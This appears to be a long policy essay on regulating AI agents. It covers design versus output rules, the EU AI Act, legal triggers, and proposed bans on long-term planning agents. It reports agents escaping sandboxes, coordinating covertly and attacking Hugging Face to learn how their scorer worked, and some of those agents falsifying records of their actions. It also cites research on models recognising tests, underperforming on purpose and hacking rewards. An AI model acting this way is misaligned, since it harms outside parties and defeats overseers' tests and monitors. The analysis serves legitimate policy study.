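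The developer chooses the period over which an agent seeks reward. Cohen has proposed an agent that works inside a sealed room and seeks only reward from the current session. If a person in the room wants to leave, the session ends before the door opens, so nothing the agent causes outside can affect its reward. It could be as intelligent as any other agent and still have no reason to take over anything beyond the room. Cohen admits that it would be inconvenient for some uses because it couldn't interact quickly with the economy. A business would therefore have an obvious reason to prefer the dangerous agent.

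People don't fit this theory well. They also learn from rewards, yet many would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they wanted. Cohen agrees, and says that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain the difference. He expects reinforcement learning to favour agents that consider different possible sources of their reward, because they would score better in a complicated world. This is plausible, but some training methods might still produce capable agents that don't seek control. Cohen grants that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but he supports a prohibition because nobody yet knows how to build those and avoid the others.

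Current agents also fit the theory imperfectly. Cohen described language models as hybrids that got most of their strength from imitating human text, with only weak reinforcement learning added. An agent that only imitated people would be about as dangerous as people are. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, so the comparison with people is now less reassuring.

Researchers have repeatedly observed systems finding unintended ways to raise their scores, which they call reward hacking. This supports a modest version of the first premise. The strong version, in which an agent seizes lasting control to protect its reward, remains theoretical. In his own article, Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current agents pursue anything like self-interest.

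### Why passing a test might prove little

To find out whether an agent would escape human control, a tester has to give it an opportunity. If the opportunity is real, a dangerous agent might take it and succeed. If it is fake, the agent might notice, and then it has good reason to behave, because the developer will release it only if it passes. In the example above, a fake opportunity reduces q to zero, so the agent does its job, just as a safe agent would.

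Testers can disguise their traps better. Cohen expects this to work for a while and then fail with the first agent that sees through the disguise. By then, hundreds of papers might have shown that the method worked on every earlier agent, but those results would not be evidence that it works on this one.

The measurable part of the argument is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

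A model that can recognise a test when asked might not do so unprompted, or might not act differently if it did. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 addresses both points. In about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some of the tests.

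Schoen and colleagues (2025), working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a similar effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Their training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But it also made the model mention more often that it was being tested, and models that did so were less likely to act covertly. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

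These results are evidence that models often recognise tests, and some evidence that recognising a test changes what they do. Nobody has shown that a model behaved well in order to escape later.

Tests are still worth running on an agent that recognises only some of them, but they become much less useful if it recognises nearly all. Suppose a dangerous agent faces 20 unrelated tests and is caught whenever it fails to recognise one. If it has a 50 percent chance of recognising each test, its chance of passing all 20 is about one in a million. That rises to 12 percent if it has a 90 percent chance of recognising each test, and to 82 percent if it has a 99 percent chance. Assuming the tests are unrelated can overstate their effectiveness, however, because a cue that gives away one test may give away all of them.

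A developer could instead test what an agent can do, and restrict it if it can escape. Cohen's proposal relies on such tests, since it applies only above some level of capability. Capability tests have the same weakness, because an agent that recognised the test could underperform on purpose. A developer can partly compensate by setting the limit well below the dangerous level.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

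Regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emissions controls fully on for the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said the software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

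American law regulated both the output of cars, by limiting emissions, and their design, by banning "defeat devices" that weaken emissions controls in normal driving. The design rule made this kind of deception an offence in itself. Supporters of design rules for agents can point out that lawmakers saw the need for one in cars, which are much simpler machines.

The comparison fails in important ways because engineers at Volkswagen wrote the software on purpose, whereas an agent could acquire a similar tendency in training without anyone intending it. Investigators in the Volkswagen case could look for a particular piece of code and the people who had approved it, but nobody can yet read a model's internal numbers reliably enough to rule out such a tendency. A ban on "defeat devices" in agents would therefore be very hard to enforce, even though it would be easy to write.

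Volkswagen's software also responded to a fixed set of signs of testing, whereas a capable agent could notice new ones. Researchers from West Virginia University exposed the cars by measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads. Each car did a little damage every day, so there was time to find the problem and recall the cars. Watching agents in normal use can also catch frequent misbehaviour, but it wouldn't help much with an agent that behaved well until it could escape.

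### Why the law's usual remedies fit agents badly

Kolt analyzes the problem using the law of agency, which governs people who act for someone else, such as brokers and employees. The person they act for, called the principal, uses incentives, monitoring and enforcement to keep these agents loyal, but Kolt argues that each of these methods works poorly on software.

A commission motivates a broker because the broker wants money. An AI agent doesn't want money unless a developer builds in that desire, and then its interests could conflict with its user's. Kolt adds that the usual problem with AI agents is competence rather than motive. A commission would not have stopped the clinics' agent from confusing boxes with cartons.

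Monitoring an AI agent is difficult when it works faster than its supervisor and does things the supervisor can't evaluate. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see a "basic tautological challenge" in having people check systems meant to improve on people. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways, and businesses might trust the monitored agent more than they should. Even good monitoring only identifies a problem, and someone still has to act on it.

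Enforcement relies on dismissal, penalties or disgrace. Dismissing an agent means switching it off, which can be expensive for a business that depends on it, and a sufficiently capable agent might resist. Fines and prison sentences do not deter software. A developer could train an agent to value its own freedom so that the threat of punishment would deter it, but this would also give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down.

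One objection is that the law can punish the company instead. Corporations can't go to prison either, but fines still influence them. Kolt doesn't dispute this, and he makes liability one of his three principles for governing agents, along with visibility into what they do and attention to the interests of people other than the user. His analysis shows that output rules can work only through the company, which has to respond to the threat of a penalty by improving training, permissions and monitoring. A company that expects to pay for the harm may do this without a design rule. The threat is weaker, and a design rule adds more, if the harm could exceed what the company owns or if nobody could trace it to the company's agent.

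### Agents without a fixed purpose

Process rules have a different weakness, which Faroldi (2026) describes in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify the risks of a system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. According to Faroldi, this works only if the system has a stable purpose, a limited number of possible misuses, and harms whose probability and severity someone can estimate, none of which is true of a general agent.

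Companies sell general-purpose agents on their ability to do whatever the user needs. "Helping users" is too broad a purpose for anyone to identify particular risks from it, and any narrower purpose would describe the product inaccurately. The maker of a coffee machine can list the few ways it can be misused, but a coding agent combines steps into sequences that its developer never thought of. The agent also changes the risks as it works, for example by sending an email or starting a transaction.

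The Act's separate provisions for general-purpose models don't depend on an intended purpose, but Faroldi argues that they still rely on the developer to foresee harms before release. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies them lists dangers specific to agents, such as evading human oversight, but many of its remedies are better suited to chatbots. A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a harmful sequence of innocent-looking steps. *Position* (2025), a paper on existential risk from AI, also treats sequences of autonomous actions as the target for regulation.

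For agents that work in closed settings, such as a coding agent confined to an isolated computer, Faroldi proposes that an assessor estimate how likely the agent is to break stated constraints. For general agents, he wants developers to build systems that treat legal norms as reasons for action, as law-abiding people do, and don't just weigh penalties against gains.

The first remedy amounts to a persuasive argument for narrow designs. An assessor can work out how much damage one order by the clinics' narrow agent can do, but would have to guess for the broad one. But Faroldi exaggerates when he writes that a coding agent's possible behaviours approach "whatever is computable". If the agent can't get around the limits on its tools, networks and credentials, those limits also restrict the harm from sequences of actions that nobody foresaw.

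The second remedy has the same testing problem. Faroldi himself says that observers can't reliably tell whether an agent accepts a norm or only complies with it. A regulator who required acceptance would have no dependable way to check that a developer had achieved it.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case for judging these arguments. OpenAI described it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, gave their own account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

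OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking tasks. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those were impossible. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat.

On July 8, one agent found a way to leave messages for others through a shared internal service. Over the next five days, the roughly 1,200 agents involved exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent assigned tasks to many of the others. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity only on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

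The agents had found a way to produce the right answers within hours. But they had read a public description of ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise the agents' scores.

Many of the agents joined the attack after writing in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One hesitated until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation. Others refused, including one that wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking."

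The incident is the most striking support so far for the first premise of Cohen and colleagues. The agents went to great lengths to try to tamper with the process that scored them. OpenAI also found that a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the main model involved had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. But the agents were trying to get a passing score within a few days, not permanent control. Some ended their own runs early to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each was only maximising its own reward.

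The evidence mostly goes against the second premise. These agents knew they were in a test, misbehaved to pass it, and wrote down their plans. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, says in a summary of the same title that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. So a test did reveal a dangerous tendency, but it did so by letting the agents do damage outside the test.

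Cohen and colleagues can answer that their argument concerns more capable agents. They could also point to the roughly 7 percent of transcripts in which agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, always in small trials. The agents were practising how to fool an automated scorer, and the same skill could help a later agent fool an auditor, though nothing in the incident shows that these agents would have tried to fool one.

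### What different rules would have changed

The model behind most of the attack was an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law limited to products on sale would not have covered it. The rules below are hypothetical, and the table assumes they also applied to development.

| Rule | Kind | When OpenAI would first have broken it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the written reasoning of agents during hacking tests, and alert staff | Design | When the July tests began | An alert more than a day before the break-in, by OpenAI's estimate |
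| Give agents under test the same software and standing instructions as ChatGPT | Design | When the July tests began | Attacks on infrastructure up to 100 times rarer or more, by OpenAI's measurement |
| Put agents in sandboxes that prevent them from contacting each other | Design | May 12, during training | Uncertain, because OpenAI believed its sandboxes did this |
| An agent must not reach the internet when its task forbids it | Output | May 26, during training | A duty to respond six weeks before the break-in |
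| An agent must not break into another company's systems | Output | July 9, at the cloud company Modal | A penalty after the harm |

The second row contains the best evidence that design matters. OpenAI retested its models in ExploitGym with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT, and their propensity to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. In the reverse of the Volkswagen case, the models had behaved far worse in the original test than they would have in the version customers use. But a rule requiring that version for every test would prevent testers from learning what a model can do without its protections, which is one purpose of testing.

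Monitoring has no such drawback. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many of its agents in training and in everyday coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that monitors would have raised the alarm in time, but that estimate deserves some caution because it is based on OpenAI's current monitors, which the company improved after studying the incident. METR couldn't check the estimate because its researchers had six days at OpenAI and a brief limited to the agents' behaviour from July 7 to 13, which excluded the safeguards.

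The third row is the hardest case for supporters of design rules. OpenAI had tested its sandboxes and thought they were secure, but the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. A law requiring isolation would have required something OpenAI believed it already had. This is a reason to require a second barrier that doesn't depend on the first, such as a monitor that can stop the run. The agents' attempts to falsify their records also support requiring independent safeguards, because a record is reliable only if the agent can't alter it. METR saw no successful change to the original transcripts.

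Changing how agents are trained is another way to intervene. The agents had no good way to give up on an impossible task, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed on the message board during the attack were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping. This may help more than any barrier, but a legislator would struggle to write it as a rule because it depends on what the model learns rather than on a feature an inspector can look for.

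Among the output rules, the ban on breaking into other companies' systems describes the harm most clearly but would have applied too late to prevent it. The rule about reaching the internet would have applied in May, before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed. An internal team saw agents get online and exchange messages late that month, but the people who handled the July security alert didn't know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A rule against near misses would have given OpenAI a legal reason to take these warnings seriously, though the company would still have needed monitors to find the violations and someone with the authority to stop the training.

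## The case against, and the problem of defining a design in law

A law requiring secure sandboxes might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI already believed that its sandboxes were secure. Opponents of design rules expect such rules to fail this way often. A legislature that prescribes a design has to know which designs are safe. It also has to describe them in terms that stay accurate as the technology changes and that a company can't escape by renaming its product.

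### What a regulator would have to know

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue against rules that fix in advance how developers must build AI or what results it must achieve. Such rules generalise, so they suit products that are similar and whose causes of failure are well understood. AI products differ in purpose, structure, training and data, and many of them change after customers start using them.

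One of their examples is a ban on the use of race in models that make decisions about people. A model can still discriminate by using postal codes, which correlate with race, and the ban might stop the developer from detecting this. A ban on memory that persists between an agent's jobs could fail similarly, because an engineer could have the agent keep its notes in a spreadsheet instead. A strict ban would also remove memory that helps an agent avoid repeating its mistakes.

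The people who would write and enforce the rules are scarce too. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) puts the staff of the EU's AI Office at 125 in late 2025, including lawyers and economists. METR alone employed 30 people, and almost all of its evaluations concern the risks of agents. The AI Office pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while METR offers research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000. Some senior jobs in AI companies' European offices pay more than $724,000.

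But other kinds of rule also need experts. A regulator who can't judge whether a sandbox is secure can't judge a company's assessment of it either. Some design rules need less expertise. An inspector doesn't need to understand how the model works to check whether the clinics' spending limit is in the ordering tool or only in the prompt. The objection about expertise is therefore much stronger against a rule about how to train a model than against one about permissions or credentials.

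Coglianese and Crum accept fixed tests for narrow products such as AI-assisted brakes. For most AI they prefer management-based regulation, a kind of process rule under which each company must manage the risks of its own systems and keep people watching them. They compare it to a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects others only if someone holds the other end. But a company often earns more by supervising its AI less. The medical supplier, for example, could document every risk and still review only 5 percent of its accounts.

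### Rules that outlast the technology

From 1940, American rules effectively required cars to have sealed-beam headlamps, in which the bulb, reflector and lens form a single unit. These were good for their time. European carmakers began using halogen bulbs in the early 1960s, but American regulators didn't allow headlamps with replaceable bulbs until 1983.

A design rule for agents could become obsolete much faster. In 2023 a legislature might have required a filter on every message a chatbot sent, and that filter would already be a poor safeguard for agents.

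Supporters can answer that a rule is sometimes meant to keep out a newer method. Suppose a developer found that agents worked faster if they reasoned in strings of numbers instead of words. A rule requiring legible reasoning would block this improvement, but it would also preserve one of the few ways people have to check an agent. The headlamp rule, by contrast, was a mistake because the newer lamps served the rule's purpose better.

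Lawmakers can also put only the goal in the statute and let a technical body update the details, as the EU does with its harmonised standards. This helps, but standards also go out of date. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that security researchers published their main classifications of attacks on agents after the drafting cycle for the European cybersecurity standard, and that the working documents of January 2026 did not yet reflect them.

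### Evidence from other industries

Scholars of regulation usually compare prescriptive standards (design rules) with performance standards (output rules). Performance standards have the better reputation because each company can seek the cheapest way to reach the required result. Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) calls their superiority largely theoretical.

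In his examples, companies met the standard but caused a different problem. When US regulators required medicine containers to resist children, companies produced caps that adults struggled to open, and some adults then left the bottles open. Early air bags passed crash tests with dummies the size of an average man but endangered children and smaller adults. In New Zealand, performance-based building rules contributed to a crisis involving up to nearly 90,000 leaky and mouldy buildings, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. A standard for AI agents could fail in the same way. If it limited how many wrong orders an agent placed without approval, the developer could comply by making the agent ask for approval so often that nobody read the requests.

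Prescription worked well for seat belts. From 1968, a federal standard required new American cars to have lap belts, with shoulder belts in front. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that the combination reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a car crash by about 45 percent. The danger was much the same in every car, one device dealt with it, and anyone could see whether a car had it. But the belts had to be worn. In the 1970s regulators tried a stricter design, in which the car wouldn't start until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress ended the requirement in 1974. Most people didn't buckle up until states began to require it in 1984.

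Prescriptive safety rules worked badly on Britain's offshore oil platforms. Explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in July 1988. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the next shift started the pump without knowing this. The operator had also added gas processing to a platform designed for oil, and the firewalls could withstand fire but not an explosion. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that many existing rules imposed particular solutions and had fallen behind the technology. Britain then required each operator to produce a safety case, a documented argument that its own installation was safe.

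In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and David Lazer argue that prescribing a technology suits companies that are similar enough for one solution to fit them all, while a performance standard suits problems where the regulator can measure the result. Where neither condition holds, as on the oil platforms, it makes more sense to require companies to manage the risk themselves.

A law could require a spending limit in code as it requires seat belts, because the limit works in much the same way for any agent that can pay. An agent's whole combination of tools, memory and permissions is more like an oil platform, where the risks depend on the particular installation and the operator has to manage them. All three approaches suit the long-term planning agents that Cohen and colleagues want to prohibit poorly. Nobody knows a standard safe design for these agents, tests may not reveal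 how they would behave, and a developer managing the risk would have to rely on those same tests.

Legislators can also write rules that fall between design and performance standards. The Mercatus Center cites a 1988 opinion in which a court observed that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring a car to have lights. Similarly, a law could require that an authorised person be able to halt an agent within a second, even if the model is malfunctioning. This rule specifies a result, but at present a developer could hardly achieve it without a stop control outside the model. The law would still allow a better method if someone invented one.

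A rule worded as a performance standard can still dictate a design. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* quotes the US Office of Management and Budget, which considers the term misleading if there is only one feasible way to meet the standard. That objection to the label is fair, but such a rule would still adapt to new technology more easily than one that described the control itself.

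### Technology neutrality in the EU AI Act

A technology-neutral law applies to a product based on what it does or what people use it for, regardless of how engineers built it. Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. It may also adapt after deployment.

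The Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues describe this as a deliberate choice that spares lawmakers from updating the text whenever architectures change. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of advice for companies, that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are sufficient to cover agents. It adds that its regulatory thinking about agents is preliminary.

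Both builds of the clinics' purchasing agent meet this definition of an AI system, so the difference between them doesn't affect whether the Act applies. The heaviest duties depend mostly on the system's intended purpose. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for listed uses in one of eight areas, such as employment or education. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, while a general coding agent usually isn't, even if both run the same model in the same kind of loop.

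The same design can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. A ranking error in a playlist wastes a few minutes, but a similar error in a hiring system can cost someone a job. A rule based only on architecture would treat the two systems alike, so it would be either too strict for the playlist system or too weak to protect job applicants.

Neutrality also makes the law harder to avoid. The Act applies to today's agents, even though the Commission proposed it in April 2021, before companies sold agents like them. A developer can't escape the Act by calling its agent an assistant. It also gains little by splitting a hiring agent into one program that scores applicants and another that schedules interviews with the highest scorers. Under draft guidelines described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, regulators would assess such linked programs as a single system, and adding a human reviewer wouldn't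 remove the high-risk classification. The high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

The EU avoided the problems that come from defining agents by their architecture. Osmond and Jego examined eleven official and academic frameworks and found technical mistakes in how each describes agents. For example, the European Data Protection Supervisor reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents. That description is only guidance, but if a law copied it, a developer could avoid the law by giving all the tools to one agent.

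The definition Osmond and Jego propose instead describes a system that pursues goals in several steps through tools, with minimal human intervention, while operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails. Read literally, it excludes agents that break their instructions, such as those that attacked Hugging Face, although these are the agents a law most needs to cover.

The drawback of neutrality is that a powerful agent can be lightly regulated because its official purpose sounds ordinary. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production system in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage at Amazon's cloud business. Writing software isn't one of the Act's eight high-risk areas. A restriction on long-term planning agents also fits poorly in a law based on purpose, because the danger, Cohen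 argues, comes from how these agents choose actions, whatever people use them for.

The EU's lawmakers didn't rely entirely on a system's purpose either. Their separate rules for general-purpose models, added late in the negotiations, include heavier duties for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and access to tools when deciding whether it belongs in that class. In April 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described agents as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). So the Act gives the Commission some room to treat agents differently because of their design, but only case by case.

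A newer EU proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, takes a middle course. The Commission presented this consumer law on November 11, 2026, and it still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), it defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without the need for human intervention. The definition covers an important group of agents without describing how they work. It would include a shopping agent that reorders household supplies, but probably not an agent that only deletes files.

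The proposal also treats the same software differently depending on who pays for it, which a rule about architecture alone couldn't do. An agent funded by subscriptions could buy without asking if the consumer had chosen that setting. If its provider received a commission from the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation.

### Rules attached to a model or a system

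Gardhouse and colleagues agree that the AI Act covers agents, but argue that it wrongly attaches its duties to discrete technical objects, namely models and systems. This approach, which they call artifact-centric, assumes that someone can identify an object's risks and assign them to a particular company. But an agent's risks also depend on its tools, its permissions and where it works, all of which can change after it goes on sale.

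Suppose the clinics add a browser and a payment tool to their narrow purchasing agent. The agent can now do much more damage, but its model's training compute is the same as before and its intended purpose is still to order supplies. Neither of the Act's main risk classifications would change, so the Act would impose no heavier duties despite the added danger.

Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which an AI agent's surroundings greatly affected its performance. Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its office, where it lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, supervised by a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better there. The same system then ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Someone who had tested it only in Anthropic's offices would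 have overestimated it.

Gardhouse and colleagues also point to companies that the Act barely reaches. An agent's abilities often depend on tools from outside firms, such as payment services. The Act counts these firms as neither model providers nor system providers, and leaves their cooperation mostly to contracts. The researchers want regulators to pay more attention to tools, permissions and interfaces, to monitor agents after release, and to draw on contract, tort and financial law, but they leave the details to future work.

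This critique most weakens the case for rules about the model and its training, and it partly supports design rules for the software and infrastructure around the model. A payment service required to refuse large unapproved purchases from any agent would protect the clinics regardless of which model they used or which tools they added later. But the rule would still have to define which software counts as an agent.

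### Five ways to decide which agents a law covers

A law that restricts some agents and not others needs a trigger, meaning a test of whether the law applies. Researchers and legislators have suggested or used at least five. The versions below include some assumed numbers so that they give definite answers:

- **Training compute:** the developer used more than 10^25 operations to train the model. Above this level, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities.
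- **Planning horizon:** the developer trained the agent to choose actions for their effects more than a week ahead. Cohen and colleagues want to restrict long-term planning agents, but the week is an assumption.
- **Length of autonomous operation:** the agent can take more than 100 actions in a row without a person's involvement. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes a limit of this kind, but the number is an assumption.
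- **Level of autonomy:** the agent is at level 4 or 5 on a scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng and co-authors. The levels describe the user's role, which goes from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.
- **Size of developer:** the developer has annual revenue above $500 million, a figure that California uses in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

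Four hypothetical systems show how these triggers differ. The first is a text-only chatbot that a large company sells, using a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The second is a coding agent that the company sells with the same model. It works on a customer's software for up to eight hours and consults the customer roughly once every 300 actions. The third is an agent that a twelve-person firm has built on an open model, which anyone can download, trained with 5 × 10^24 operations. It runs online shops day and night, setting prices and paying suppliers without approval. The fourth is the large company's internal research agent, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It runs two-week experiments, and its researchers read a report at the end.

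The table is based on the assumption that the law aims at agents that could do serious damage before a person intervened. The law should therefore cover all of the systems except the chatbot.

| | Training compute | Planning horizon | Length of operation | Level of autonomy | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Wrongly caught | Rightly left out | Rightly left out | Rightly left out | Wrongly caught |
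| Coding agent | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Small firm's agent | Missed | Unclear | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Internal research agent | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |

A law limited to products on sale would not cover the research agent or the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, whichever trigger the law used.

Training compute is the easiest of the technical triggers to apply, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common formula multiplies the number of adjustable values in a model by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion values and 15 trillion fragments, the formula gives about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. But it doesn't measure what the model can act on, so the result is the same whether the developer puts the model in a chatbot or lets it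 spend money with a company card. A legislature worried about dangerous knowledge might still want the law to cover the chatbot.

Osogami adds that much of an agent's ability comes from computation done while it runs, such as trying several plans and comparing them. A limit on that computation would be hard to apply because agents can save results and reuse them later, so it isn't clear where one run ends. An agent can also learn from a long search and then repeat the result in a single step. Many people can run the same agent in parallel. If each run had a 1 percent chance of finding a harmful shortcut, 100 independent runs would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, even if each run used far less computation than the limit allowed.

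The planning horizon is the criterion most closely tied to the reason for worrying about long-term planning agents, but it is hard to observe. A developer's records show how long its training tasks lasted, not how far ahead the finished agent plans. Nobody trained the small firm's agent to plan for a year, but its instructions might be to maximise a shop's annual profit, and its memory might let it pursue that goal for months. The proposal of Cohen and colleagues also depends on how capable an agent is. As Osogami notes, the only specific measure of capability they suggest is the resources used in training, which has the same problems as training compute.

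The level of autonomy has the advantage that an inspector can see much of it in the product, by checking when the agent needs its user. Feng and co-authors treat it as a choice the developer makes separately from the agent's capability. Osmond and Jego, who define an agent as a loop with tools, object to autonomy scales in general. They warn that a law starting at level 4 would create a safe harbour for level 3 agents, which can already plan and act. The coding agent in the table would fall within that safe harbour, because it stays at level 3 by consulting the customer now and then. A single agent may also have several levels, if a user can switch off its approval requests in the settings.

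Defining a law's scope by the size of the developer avoids most technical questions and covers everything a company builds, including tools it never sells. It also spares small firms the cost of compliance, which partly answers the charge that regulation protects large companies from competition. California's law adds a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so it doesn't cover a supermarket chain just for having high revenue. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on large developers. Gardhouse and colleagues object that both laws may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies. In the table, for example, the small firm's agent needs less supervision from its users than any product the large company sells, and its developer has the least money to pay for the damage.

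Length of operation does best in the table, partly because the example's agents are simple and act one step at a time. Osogami reasons that regulators could allow sequences of T actions once they had enough evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions were very low-risk. A developer would submit a list of permitted actions, a maximum length and evidence about shorter sequences. The limit would rise as evidence accumulated.

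That evidence would be limited. An agent with 20 possible actions at each step has 8,000 possible sequences of three actions, but about 10 trillion sequences of ten. Testers could try only a tiny fraction of the longer sequences, so the evidence would mostly show what the agent usually does, not what it might do given a rare opportunity. Osogami presents the method as a baseline for further research, not a complete solution.

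Counting actions is also difficult. Agents that work together can each stay below the limit, so Osogami would count their actions jointly. But he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. He suggests an agent could track its own actions and shut itself down at the limit, but the counter would be safer in the software around the model, as a spending limit would be.

A simple count of actions would also cover an agent that reads 10,000 stock records and changes nothing. Osogami therefore allows regulators to count only actions with tangible effects outside the agent, such as payments or messages to people. This would exempt the stock-reading agent, but a coding agent can write a program that sends a thousand emails and start it with a single command. The law would have to treat each email as an action, and the developer would need software that could count them.

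## Bans, licences and waiting periods for some designs

Once a law defines the agents it covers, it can prohibit them, make developers get permission before releasing them, let the government block particular models, or require a waiting period before a new model does certain work. Researchers, members of Congress and Anthropic have proposed laws of all these kinds, but none of the proposals below had become law by early December 2026. The proposals differ most in what happens when nobody can tell whether an agent is safe.

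### A ban on long-term planning agents

Cohen and colleagues propose banning long-term planning agents that are capable enough to be dangerous until researchers learn how to build them safely. A legislature would write their definition of a long-term planning agent into law, and a regulator would decide which of these agents are capable enough to prohibit. The regulator couldn't safely test whether an agent would escape human control, so it would rely on indirect signs. On the Center for AI Policy's podcast, Cohen suggested listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape and take over infrastructure, then estimating the resources and training methods that could produce them. Developers could not use that level of resources or more to build a long-term planning agent.

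Training compute is one such resource, though Cohen calls it a crude measure. In September 2024 he thought the right limit might be 10 to the "20 something", or perhaps "30 something", operations. A limit of 10^30 would be 100,000 times as high as one of 10^25, so a regulator would have to narrow that range before the ban could start.

Cohen would exempt models that only imitate people, but he grants that a developer might be able to retrain an imitator to pursue some other goal and give it abilities beyond any person's. A company could then lawfully train an imitator with 10^27 operations and turn it into a prohibited agent with another 10^25. If a limit counted only the retraining, the company could easily stay below it.

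The proposal in *Science* therefore needs its other two parts, reporting duties for developers and controls on the resources used to build such agents. A large model or a data centre is easier for an inspector to find than a developer's plan to build a long-term planning agent. A regulator who knew which companies held the most capable imitators, and which were retraining one, could step in before the agent existed.

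Cohen doubts that anyone can draw a tight boundary around the dangerous agents, and he wants the rules relaxed as the science improves. But it's hard to see what evidence would be enough to relax them. Nobody could build a prohibited agent to show that it was safe, and by Cohen's own argument, tests on weaker agents reveal little about stronger ones. The evidence would have to come mostly from theory, so the ban could last a very long time.

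### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation for a broader ban, which would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause work on many less capable systems. They introduced it later that month as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and both bills are in committee.

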